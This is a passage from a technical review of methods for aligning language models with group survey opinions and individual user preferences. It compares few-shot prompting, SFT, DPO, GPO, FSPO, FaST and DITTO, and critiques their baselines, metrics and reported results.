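Adding DPO to SFT gave no improvement here. The full method beat plain SFT by 2.6 points, of which 1.1 came from putting retrieved examples in the prompt, 0.9 from the rejected translations and 0.6 from the third part of the loss. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

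The full method needed the retrieved examples to improve on CPO. In another test, it scored 95.3 with the most similar example and 93.6 with the same fixed example for every sentence, which was no better than CPO without any example. On WMT24, a separate set of translations, ordinary few-shot prompting of the base model scored 81.4, SFT 83.2, CPO 85.1 and the full method 85.4. If plain SFT had been the only baseline, the whole gain would have been attributed to the preference loss, although part of it came from the prompt.

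## Matching the survey opinions of groups and individuals

Unlike pooled preference data, opinion surveys record who gave each answer, so researchers can use them to test whether a model matches the views of one group. The model gets a group's answers to some questions and has to predict how the group's answers to another question are distributed. For example, if 60% of a group says it is "very worried" about climate change, 30% "somewhat worried" and 10% "not worried", the model has to predict all three percentages.

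### Scoring a predicted distribution

For questions with ordered options like these, Zhao, Dang and Grover use an alignment score:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[1 - \frac{W(P_1(q), P_2(q))}{N-1}\right].$$

Here $Q$ is the set of test questions, $P_1(q)$ and $P_2(q)$ are the predicted and actual distributions for question $q$, and $N$ is its number of options. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole group by one option counts as 1. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

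If a model predicts (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the group above, 0.4 of the answers must move two steps to match the group's actual distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the distance is 0.8 and the score is $1 - 0.8/2 = 0.60$. A uniform guess of one third for each option has a distance of 0.5 and scores 0.75, as does always answering "very worried".

A model with no information about the group can therefore score 0.75. On a question that splits a group 40–30–30, a uniform guess scores 0.95, while always choosing the most popular answer scores 0.55. Because confident predictions score much lower when a group is divided, a results table needs to include the uniform guess.

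For the dataset with many questions whose options have no natural order, Zhao, Dang and Grover replace $W/(N-1)$ with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the shares option by option. If everyone in a group picks the first of three options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.5 on the ordered measure, and a model that always picks the third scores 0. The Jensen–Shannon distance gives both models the same score, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

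### Few-shot prompting below the unprompted model

In 2023, Zhao, Dang and Grover compared few-shot prompting and SFT with their own method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO). They used Alpaca-7B, which had SFT on 52,000 instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat, which had both SFT and preference training. Both models are old, and neither is small. The OpinionQA dataset supplied 500 questions from US surveys and 22 demographic groups, such as Republicans, Hindus and people earning less than $30,000. The GlobalOpinionQA dataset supplied 2,554 questions and 14 countries.

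Each method that learned from a group's answers got the same number of answered questions from the test group, 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama. The methods ranked as follows on OpinionQA:

| Method | Information about the test group | Training on other groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted model | None | No | Level with a uniform guess for Alpaca, below it for Llama |
| Description in the prompt | The group's defining attribute | No | Better than the unprompted model |
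| Few-shot prompting | 15 or 20 answered questions | No | Worse than the unprompted model |
| SFT per group | 15 or 20 answered questions | No | Better than prompting |
| Context-conditioned SFT | 15 or 20 answered questions | Yes | Second best |
| GPO | 15 or 20 answered questions | Yes | Best |

GPO outperformed context-conditioned SFT by 7.1% on average. It also outperformed the next-best method on GlobalOpinionQA by 8.4%. Context-conditioned SFT ranked only third on that dataset with Alpaca.

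The SFT baseline might have done better with a different loss. It trains on answers drawn at random from the group. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) includes a baseline that instead uses a KL loss to train the probabilities of the first answer token directly towards the share of the group that chose each answer. Both losses are lowest at the same point, but the KL loss avoids the noise from random draws.

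### The preference module and its extra data

GPO leaves the language model's weights alone and trains a separate six-layer transformer, the preference module, to predict a group's shares:

1. The language model reads each question together with one of its options. The average of its internal vectors over all the tokens becomes a single vector, $x_i$. The share of the group that chose the option is $y_i$.
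2. For each training step, the developer picks a group, shows the module the shares for some questions, and hides the rest.
3. The module learns to predict the hidden shares from the visible ones.
4. For a new group, the module reads the 15 or 20 answered questions and predicts the shares for the others, with no further training. A softmax makes the shares for each question add up to one.

With $m$ visible shares out of $n$, training maximises

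$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}^g\big)\right].$$

The module ignores the order of the examples, and its predictions for different options do not affect one another. An ordinary transformer without these properties scored 2 to 4 points lower. Adding a description of the group didn't help. With 80% of the groups used for training, it lowered the score on OpinionQA from 0.946 to 0.926. Zhao, Dang and Grover suggest that the module lacks the general knowledge to interpret a description.

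The module learns mostly from other groups. With 80% of the 22 groups in training, it can learn from about 18 groups and up to 500 questions each, or 9,000 answer distributions, while SFT per group trains on only 15. GPO's lead over SFT per group therefore reflects far more data as well as a better method. The comparison with context-conditioned SFT is fairer because both methods train on other groups.

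The extra data may also closely resemble the test data. All the US groups answered the same questions, and the module appears to train on other groups' answers to the questions it must later predict for a new group. The groups also overlap, since one respondent can be a woman, a Democrat and a college graduate. Zhao, Dang and Grover did not include a simple control that predicts the average of the training groups' answers to each question. If that average were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the climate question, the control would score 0.90 for the group with answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) without using any of that group's own answers.

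### Whether a better prompt would rescue the baseline

Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect that few-shot prompting did badly because the models had seen little text in the format of the prompt. The prompt lists earlier questions with the group's answers as percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 35%, C: 40%", and ends with an instruction to pick one option as a member of the group. The score is based on the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters.

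Unfamiliarity may be only part of the problem, because the score doesn't measure the task set in the prompt. A model that understood the examples perfectly could follow the instruction by putting nearly all its probability on the most popular answer, and it would then score about 0.55 on a question where the group's answers split 40–30–30. Better use of the examples could therefore lower the score.

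The layout can still help. For Nigeria, few-shot prompting with Llama2-13B-chat scored higher with more examples before levelling off. Context-conditioned SFT uses the same layout and did much better, so training may have taught the models to use it. But the training data also included other groups' answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) still uses few-shot prompts of this kind, with five questions and the group's real answer distribution for each.

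In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer on behalf of individual people whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The model gave the same answer for everyone. Asking it instead for the percentage of people who would give each answer, then drawing individual answers from that distribution, restored the variety but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Some loss is expected, because always giving the most popular answer matches more individuals than drawing from the true distribution does.

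The prompt could also contain different examples. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) pairs the demographic profiles of 15 or 20 people with their survey answers, and in one of its two surveys, all the examples for a prediction answer the same question. Adding other groups' answers to the test question would give few-shot prompting some of the information that GPO gets in training. Asking for percentages might raise the baseline above the unprompted model, but without those answers it would still have less information than GPO.

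### From groups to individuals

Each person gives only one answer to a survey question, so the measure for individuals is the share of answers that a method predicts correctly. Zhao, Dang and Grover took 100 people from each of 15 OpinionQA surveys and used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18. With Alpaca-7B, GPO was the most accurate method on all 15 topics.

Fine-tuning a separate model for each person takes a lot of compute, so the results for individual SFT cover only gun policy. Training one for each of five people per survey would have covered every subject with 75 models. A method's accuracy reflects individual differences only if it is higher than the accuracy of predicting the most popular answer for everyone.

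### AlignSurvey: three examples against thousands

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, compared a plain prompt, three examples and SFT on newer models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the main tests, the model reads a person's demographic profile and predicts that person's answer to a question. Group scores compare the predicted and actual distributions by Wasserstein distance, so lower is better. These are the results for the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, and for a separate test of whether groups in China felt positive, neutral or negative about social issues:

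| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Three examples | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, accuracy | Mistral 7B | 3.2% | 10.3% | 51.1% |
| GSS, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 6.9% | 51.4% |
| GSS, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.3% | 26.9% | 51.5% |
| GSS, distance | Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| GSS, distance | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| GSS, distance | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
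| Attitudes, distance | Mistral 7B | 1.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attitudes, distance | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Attitudes, distance | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

SFT did much better than few-shot prompting on the GSS, but it used far more data. The prompts contained three examples, while the fine-tuned models trained first on 411,174 records from four other surveys and 44,021 interview dialogues, and then on the benchmark's own tasks, which included 18,922 GSS items.

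The low accuracies also suggest that the untrained models often failed to answer in the required form. Lin, Yuan and colleagues reduced rating scales to three or four options, so random guessing on those questions would be right at least a quarter of the time, but Llama's accuracy was only 1.6%. The model had to give both the letter and the wording of its choice, and a reply in any other form could count as wrong whatever opinion it expressed.

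An ablation supports this reading. Llama reached 50.3% on the GSS after training only on the other surveys and interviews, compared with 51.4% after the full procedure. Llama therefore made nearly all of its accuracy gain without training on any GSS items. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of public opinion, but much of it could come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice survey.

On attitudes, prompting with three examples did as well as SFT. This is the best result for few-shot prompting in these survey tests, but it rests on only 36 test items, and the distances for the plain prompt look odd. With three labels one step apart, a uniform guess is at most 1.0 from the truth, yet all three models were at least 1.5 away with the plain prompt. Either the distance uses another scale or the models' output was often unusable. If the output was often unusable, the three examples may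 mainly have shown the models how to format their answers.

### Small models and unseen questions

More recent work includes models small enough to run on a phone. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3.5-2B and two 4-billion-parameter models on answers from the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question.

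To measure whether the model's answers varied as much as people's, the researchers divided how often two of the model's answers agree by how often two random group members agree. If a group's members choose among three answers with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), two of them agree $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46\%$ of the time. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself 100% of the time, so its ratio is $1/0.46 \approx 2.2$. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the group's. The ratio doesn't test whether the model chooses each answer as often as the group does, since a model that predicted (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) would also have a ratio of 1.

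Before training, Gemma 2 2B had median ratios of 2.1 to 2.4 on the three surveys. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, but training on small samples raised its ratio to as much as 2.2 on the GSS. With more than about 3,000 training examples, each one person's answer to one question, every model stayed within 10% of the right ratio on every survey. An SFT baseline trained on only a few dozen answers could therefore have a less accurate spread of opinion than the original small model.

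The predicted distributions also became more accurate. With all the training data, the median share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. For respondents whom the models had not seen in training or validation, it fell from 38–80% to 19–28%, though some of those human distributions are based on as few as five answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on the same questions used in training and did not test few-shot prompting. Adding prompts with 15 answered questions to their design would provide the missing comparison between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for small models.

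*Polypersona* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of TinyLlama 1.1B and Phi-2 outperformed several larger models at writing survey responses. But its scores measure overlap in wording, and a response can share many words with a real one while expressing the opposite opinion.

Opinions are harder to match on questions that were not in the training data. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested it on six others, with respondents from 12 countries. SFT raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%, but always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%. DPO reached 53.0% and brought the model's answer distributions closer to the human ones than SFT did (a distance of 0.73 against 0.89), but it retained slightly less of the spread in human answers.

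The starting model matters here too. In Ziaei's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with 1.22 times the human spread, while a version with SFT on general instructions had only 0.59 times. Without any survey training, the base model also had the smallest distance of any model in the study, 0.52. A 70B model is limited evidence about a 1-billion-parameter model, but a survey study that starts from an instruct model may begin with much of the variety already gone.

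Fine-tuning on surveys can also damage other abilities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that training on OpinionQA lowered performance on almost all of 15 randomly chosen general-knowledge topics. Both the survey and the knowledge questions use lettered options, and the paper suggests that training on the survey's letters confuses the model about letters in other tests.

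The value of SFT depends on what a researcher wants to predict. In the preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a plain prompt ranked questions by average answer slightly better than two fine-tuned models, with rank correlations of 0.71 against 0.69 and 0.64. Fine-tuning improved the ranking of questions by how much people disagreed, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 for the two models.

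## Writing open-ended answers to suit individual users

An assistant has to write new text, whereas a model that answers surveys only assigns percentages to a fixed list of options. The phone user's eight pairs show only which of two finished answers she liked better, so they give the assistant little guidance on what to write. One way to address this is to train the model on other people's preferences first, which also worked best in Zhao, Dang and Grover's survey tests. Singh and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation).

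### How FSPO learns to adapt

Each training step in FSPO has four parts:

1. Pick a user and draw a few of that user's pairs at random, usually four or eight.
2. Put these pairs in the prompt, followed by the question from another of the user's pairs.
3. Compute the margin between the preferred and rejected answers to that question, and compare it with IPO's fixed target.
4. Change the weights to bring the margin closer to the target.

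As in context-conditioned SFT, disagreement between users teaches the model to use the pairs in the prompt. Suppose two users made opposite choices between the same two answers. Let $h$ be the margin in favour of the first answer and $t$ the target. A model that ignores the pairs has the same $h$ for both users, so its total loss is

$$(h-t)^2 + (-h-t)^2 = 2h^2 + 2t^2.$$

A model that doesn't use the pairs minimises its loss at $h = 0$, where it favours neither answer and the loss is $2t^2$. If the model uses the pairs, it can have a margin of $t$ for one user and $-t$ for the other, which reduces the loss to zero.

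After training, a new user's pairs go into the prompt and the weights stay fixed.

Singh and colleagues trained FSPO with one pass through the data using context-conditioned SFT and a second using the IPO loss. The SFT baseline therefore appears to be the FSPO model after the first pass. They don't report a model trained with SFT for both passes, so FSPO's lead over this baseline includes the effect of extra training.

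### Synthetic users

The largest test, Roleplay, has 1,500 users, who are personas written by a language model, although one sentence of the paper calls them real. Each began as a combination of age, region and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, answered them from different viewpoints. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. So most Roleplay preferences are about what an answer recommends, unlike the phone user's preference for how it is written.

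The different viewpoints gave the users more varied answers to choose between. When Llama 3.2 3B Instruct simply answered the same question ten times, the answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94, where 1 is identical. Asking for viewpoints and using several models reduced this to 0.71.

To make vague personas choose consistently, GPT-4o picked an answer at random whenever a description didn't settle a choice, then added a trait that would explain the answer. This combined some traits by chance, so the personas' tastes may not be related in the ways real people's are.

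### How much of the gain is personal

GPT-4o read each persona's description and judged which answer suited that person better. These are the win rates against the untouched model, for users and questions that were not in the training data:

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | 50.0% |
| Context-conditioned SFT | Labelled pairs | 62.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | Labelled pairs | 63.2% |
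| IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | Labelled pairs | 90.3% |
| Untouched model with the true description | Full description | 90.9% |

FSPO beat few-shot prompting by 19 points and context-conditioned SFT by 20. But IPO without any information about the user also beat both baselines by more than 9 points. It gained 22.4 points over the original model, about two-thirds of FSPO's 32.6-point gain, so much of FSPO's advantage probably comes from writing answers that users in general prefer. The training answers came partly from much larger models, and GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, which could inflate the trained models' scores.

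Personalisation does seem to help. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, FSPO would beat the IPO model in about 64% of direct comparisons, but Singh and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The advantage over IPO also depends on having enough pairs. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one pair in the prompt, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four pairs, it was no better than the IPO model, which was given no information about the user. With eight pairs but only a tenth of the training data, it won 70.1%.

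Context-conditioned SFT did no better than prompting the untrained model with the same pairs, which is surprising after a full pass through hundreds of thousands of examples. A low learning rate may have weakened the baseline. Singh and colleagues recommend $10^{-7}$ for SFT, the lowest of three rates they tried and a hundredth of the rate that Harada and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they chose it for the baseline's score or because it gave FSPO a good starting point.

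### Predicting a description of the user

The bottom row of the table helps explain why few-shot prompting did poorly. The untouched model won 90.9% of comparisons when its prompt described the user, so it could already write suitable answers. It had trouble working out what the user liked from the pairs. The 90.9% figure may be somewhat inflated because the judge read the same description and could reward an answer for echoing it.

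Singh and colleagues therefore trained a version of FSPO to write a description of the user before answering. During training, the model generated several descriptions from a user's pairs and learned to prefer those closer to the true one. This raised the win rate from 82.6% to 90.3%.

The descriptions can still miss a lot. One persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger who wanted financial security and was interested in living in a van. Based on her choices, the model described her as someone who values nature, human connection and personal growth over material wealth. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens and local conservation projects, but no work abroad. Training this version also requires a true description of every user in the training data, which is easy to get in a simulation but hard to get from real people.

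### Explanations and reviews

Two other tests used simpler preferences. ELIX, short for "Explain Like I'm X", asks the model to explain something at the right level for the user. In the easy version, the user is at one of five levels, from elementary school to expert. In the hard version, 550 users know more about some subjects than others. The win rates against the untouched model were:

| Method | ELIX-easy | ELIX-hard |
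|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 92.4% | 81.4% |
| Context-conditioned SFT | 91.2% | 82.9% |
| FSPO | 97.8% | 91.8% |

Few-shot prompting works far better here than on Roleplay. If a user always picks the explanation written for a child, a few pairs are enough to show what she wants. The two baselines again score almost the same, and FSPO's lead is smaller on the easy version because 92% leaves little room for improvement.

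The Reviews test is the closest to the phone user's case. The model writes about films, television programmes and books for users who want either concise or verbose reviews and either positive or negative ones. "New combinations" are users whose pair of preferences, such as concise and negative, did not appear together in training:

| Method | Pairs in the prompt | Users seen in training | New combinations |
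|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 4 | 66.6% | 61.9% |
| Context-conditioned SFT | 4 | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| FSPO | 4 | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | 8 | 69.1% | 59.1% |
| Context-conditioned SFT | 8 | 65.6% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 8 | 80.4% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | 8 | 92.3% | 84.6% |

With eight pairs, context-conditioned SFT beat few-shot prompting by 11.6 points on new combinations, and FSPO beat SFT by only 2.9 more. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore came without a preference loss. On users seen in training, the SFT model did slightly worse than prompting and trailed FSPO by nearly 15 points. Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference. Neither test includes the IPO model without user information, so it's unclear how much of FSPO's lead comes from better general quality.

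### What real people chose

Singh and colleagues also tested the Roleplay model on 50 people recruited online. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. The model then used these choices to answer 11 new questions, and each person compared its answers with a baseline's without knowing which was which. People preferred FSPO's answers to the untouched model's 68.2% of the time and to an SFT model's 72.3% of the time. The SFT model had trained on answers from the same dataset but had no information about the user. FSPO won more often against the SFT model than against the untouched model, so SFT may have made the answers slightly worse.

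Singh and colleagues ran a binomial test to check whether chance could explain the result, and got a p-value of $5.65 \times 10^{-9}$. The test treats every verdict as independent, but each person gave 11 and they describe no adjustment for this, so the true p-value is probably much larger.

The conclusion holds even under an extreme correction that counts each person's 11 verdicts as one. If all 50 people took part in the comparison, a 50% win rate would then have a standard error of 7.1 points, and FSPO's 68.2% would still be 2.6 standard errors above 50%.

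The bigger problem is that the study with real people didn't compare FSPO with the IPO model. On synthetic users, IPO beat the original model 72.4% of the time without any information about those users. Real people preferred FSPO 68.2% of the time, but this could be entirely because its answers were better in general, rather than from personalization. Giving some people answers based on someone else's nine choices would have tested this.

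The study also removed some differences that people might care about. To match FSPO, Singh and colleagues told the untouched model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs and offer the same number of suggestions, so a user who likes short answers couldn't get them.

The best evidence that a user's own choices help FSPO comes from PRISM, the dataset of real users' choices that Ryan and colleagues also used. FSPO picked the answer the user preferred 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for IPO without user information. Ryan and colleagues report much lower accuracies, partly because they selected harder pairs. Singh and colleagues did not have the model write answers for these users and report no few-shot prompting or SFT result on PRISM.

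### Training separate weights for each user

Unlike FSPO, three studies train on one user's examples at a time, so they can compare separate SFT for each user with few-shot prompting. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users who had each answered a questionnaire. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used a few texts by each of 20 authors, and *YNTP-100* used people's conversations with a chatbot.

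| Study | Models tuned | Examples from each user | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thonet and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50 or 64 | Depends on the measure |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 | SFT for 17 of 20 authors |
| *YNTP-100* | Open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two from OpenAI | Four days of conversation | SFT on all five models |

Only one of the three studies used a small model, and it was the only one without a clear winner. It is also the fairest comparison of the two methods, because both used the same model and the same preferred answers.

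### FaST: fewer than 100 choices per user

Thonet and colleagues built two questionnaires. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy game, each with three possible actions, and ELIP has 100 general questions, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o chose the actions for ten game characters in DnD and the answers for eight users in ELIP. These users differed in whether they wanted simple or expert answers, short or detailed ones, and a friendly or impersonal tone.

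FaST turns a user's choices into a small set of weights. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire without anyone's choices and lists 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour or technical detail. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. For user $u$, the reward of answer $r$ to question $q$ is

$$R_u(q,r) = \sum_{f=1}^{20} \lambda_{u,f}\,\phi_f(q,r),$$

where $\phi_f$ is the score on feature $f$ and $\lambda_{u,f}$ is how much the user cares about it. A softmax turns the rewards of the possible answers into probabilities, and training picks the weights that make the user's actual choices most probable.

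Suppose the phone user has a weight of −1 for length and 0.5 for plain wording. A short answer that scores 1 for length and 5 for plainness has a reward of $-1 + 2.5 = 1.5$. A long answer that scores 5 for length and 3 for plainness has a reward of $-5 + 1.5 = -3.5$. The model would predict a 99% chance that she chooses the short answer.

Learning 20 numbers takes little computation. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fully fine-tuning a conventional reward model for them took about 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU. FaST then has the language model write several answers to each question and uses the reward to rank them. It trains the model with either SFT on the best answer or DPO on the ranked answers, and repeats the process.

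A judge model rated how well the answers suited each user on a five-point scale and also compared them with the untouched model's answers:

| Method | DnD: gain in rating | ELIP: gain in rating | DnD: win rate | ELIP: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, all examples | 0.24 | 0.30 | 73.6% | 66.3% |
| The same, describing the user first | 0.32 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| SFT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 69.7% | 68.3% |
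| DPO | 0.32 | 0.54 | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| FaST with SFT | 0.46 | 0.57 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| FaST with DPO | 0.48 | 0.42 | 82.1% | 73.4% |

SFT had higher ratings than ordinary few-shot prompting on both questionnaires, but prompting had the higher win rate on DnD. Asking the model to describe the user before answering improved every prompting result. With this step, prompting had higher win rates than SFT on both questionnaires but a lower rating on ELIP. The step needs no training and only a little more computation, so it would make a good extra baseline for FSPO's predicted descriptions.

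DPO beat SFT on all four measures. It also trained on the rejected answers, which gave it 128 pairs for each DnD character and 150 for each ELIP user, compared with 64 and 50 answers for SFT. DPO's gains were larger and more consistent here than they usually were when everyone shared one preference. One reason could be that an instruct model's default answers are good in general but wrong for a particular user, so the rejected answers contain more for the model to unlearn.

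FaST with SFT shows how much the choice of training answers matters. Its last step is ordinary SFT on the model's own answers, selected by the reward, together with the best answer found so far. On DnD, this raised the gain in rating from 0.27 to 0.46. The available actions were often too cautious for Grog, a half-orc who charges at most problems. The actions he had chosen averaged only 2.87 out of 5, compared with 3.46 across all characters, so SFT on them would mostly teach the model to imitate the least bad option. FaST inferred what he liked about them and could reward bolder actions that were not on the list, so its own answers for Grog averaged 3.30.

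The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because the results come from only eight or ten simulated users. The results also average scores on the test questions with scores on the validation questions, which Thonet and colleagues used to choose the reward models. The phone user would have only eight answered questions, fewer than the 16 at which Thonet and colleagues report that FaST still works well.

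### DITTO: seven texts by each author

Shaikh and colleagues start from demonstrations instead of choices. Their method, DITTO, creates preference pairs by treating a person's own text as better than anything the model writes:

1. Train the model briefly with SFT on the person's texts.
2. Have it write several answers to each of the same prompts.
3. Apply DPO, mostly with the person's text as the preferred answer and the model's answer as the rejected one.
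4. Generate new answers with the updated model and repeat.

About 70% of the pairs use the current model's answers, 20% use answers from earlier rounds, and the other 10% treat newer answers as better than older ones. A few texts can therefore produce any number of pairs without further work from the user.

In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B Instruct with ten authors of emails and blog posts and ten journalists. Each method got seven texts per author. GPT-4 compared the outputs with another text by the same author and picked the closer match. These are the average win rates against the other methods:

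| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, plain prompt | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot prompting | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4, few-shot prompting | 63.9% | 53.7% |

On average, SFT beat few-shot prompting of the same model by 10 points on emails and blog posts and by 34 on news. But it was much less reliable. Its win rate ranged from 18% to 86% across the ten email and blog authors, and it did worse than prompting for three of them.

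Few-shot prompting worked poorly because the instruct model's own style still showed in its output, and changing the number of examples didn't help. Results were worse with the base version of Mistral, where few-shot prompting and SFT each won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO, probably because a model can't learn both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person from only a few texts.

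Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to write or edit four emails each and then compare the methods on new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5% and few-shot prompting 51.6%. But the prompted model was GPT-4 and the fine-tuned one was Mistral 7B, so the study doesn't show which method works better on the same model. Each method took part in 128 comparisons, and the 4-point difference between the two baselines is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate. Prompts that the participants wrote themselves won 46.9%, although many of the participants were doctoral students who were used to working with language models.

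*Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta et al., 2024) makes a similar comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter model that writes style rules for a much larger one. With GPT-4o as the judge, this system beat few-shot prompting 62.0% of the time and SFT 83.9%. Model size may explain part of the gap between the two baselines, because few-shot prompting used large models such as Llama 3 70B, while SFT used only the 8-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators also complained that the fine-tuned model made up important details.

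The phone user hasn't written any answers, so DITTO would have to treat her eight preferred answers as demonstrations. Answers she picked are a weaker guide than ones she wrote or corrected. Shaikh and colleagues report that learning from demonstrations took about a tenth as many examples as learning from pairwise choices. An app could therefore ask her to edit two or three answers, although editing an answer would take longer than choosing between a pair.

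### YNTP-100: predicting a person's next reply

The people in *YNTP-100* talked to chatbot characters for five days in English, Chinese or Japanese. The methods learned from the first four days and then predicted what each person wrote on the fifth. Six automatic measures, three for content and three for style, score the predictions. The benchmark rescales each measure so that 0 is the average of all the methods and models tested and 1 is one standard deviation above it. These are the averages across measures and languages:

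| Model | Plain prompt | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.10 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.45 | 0.46 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.66 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3 ELYZA 8B | Below −0.46 | 0.49 | 0.89 | Below −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.76 | Below −0.46 | 0.22 | −0.46 |

Fine-tuning scored highest on every model, though it tied with few-shot prompting on Qwen3 14B. Its advantage was mainly in style, where it beat prompting on all four models with published scores for both. On content, few-shot prompting did better on Qwen3 14B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning suits a user who cares about length and wording, but the measures favour it because they give higher scores to text that closely matches the user's own, which is what fine-tuning trains the model to produce.

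DPO's low scores are weak evidence about preference optimisation in general. On Qwen3 14B, all 18 of its scores (six measures in three languages) were within a quarter of a standard deviation of the plain prompt's. Training seems to have hardly changed the model, perhaps because the training settings were too weak.
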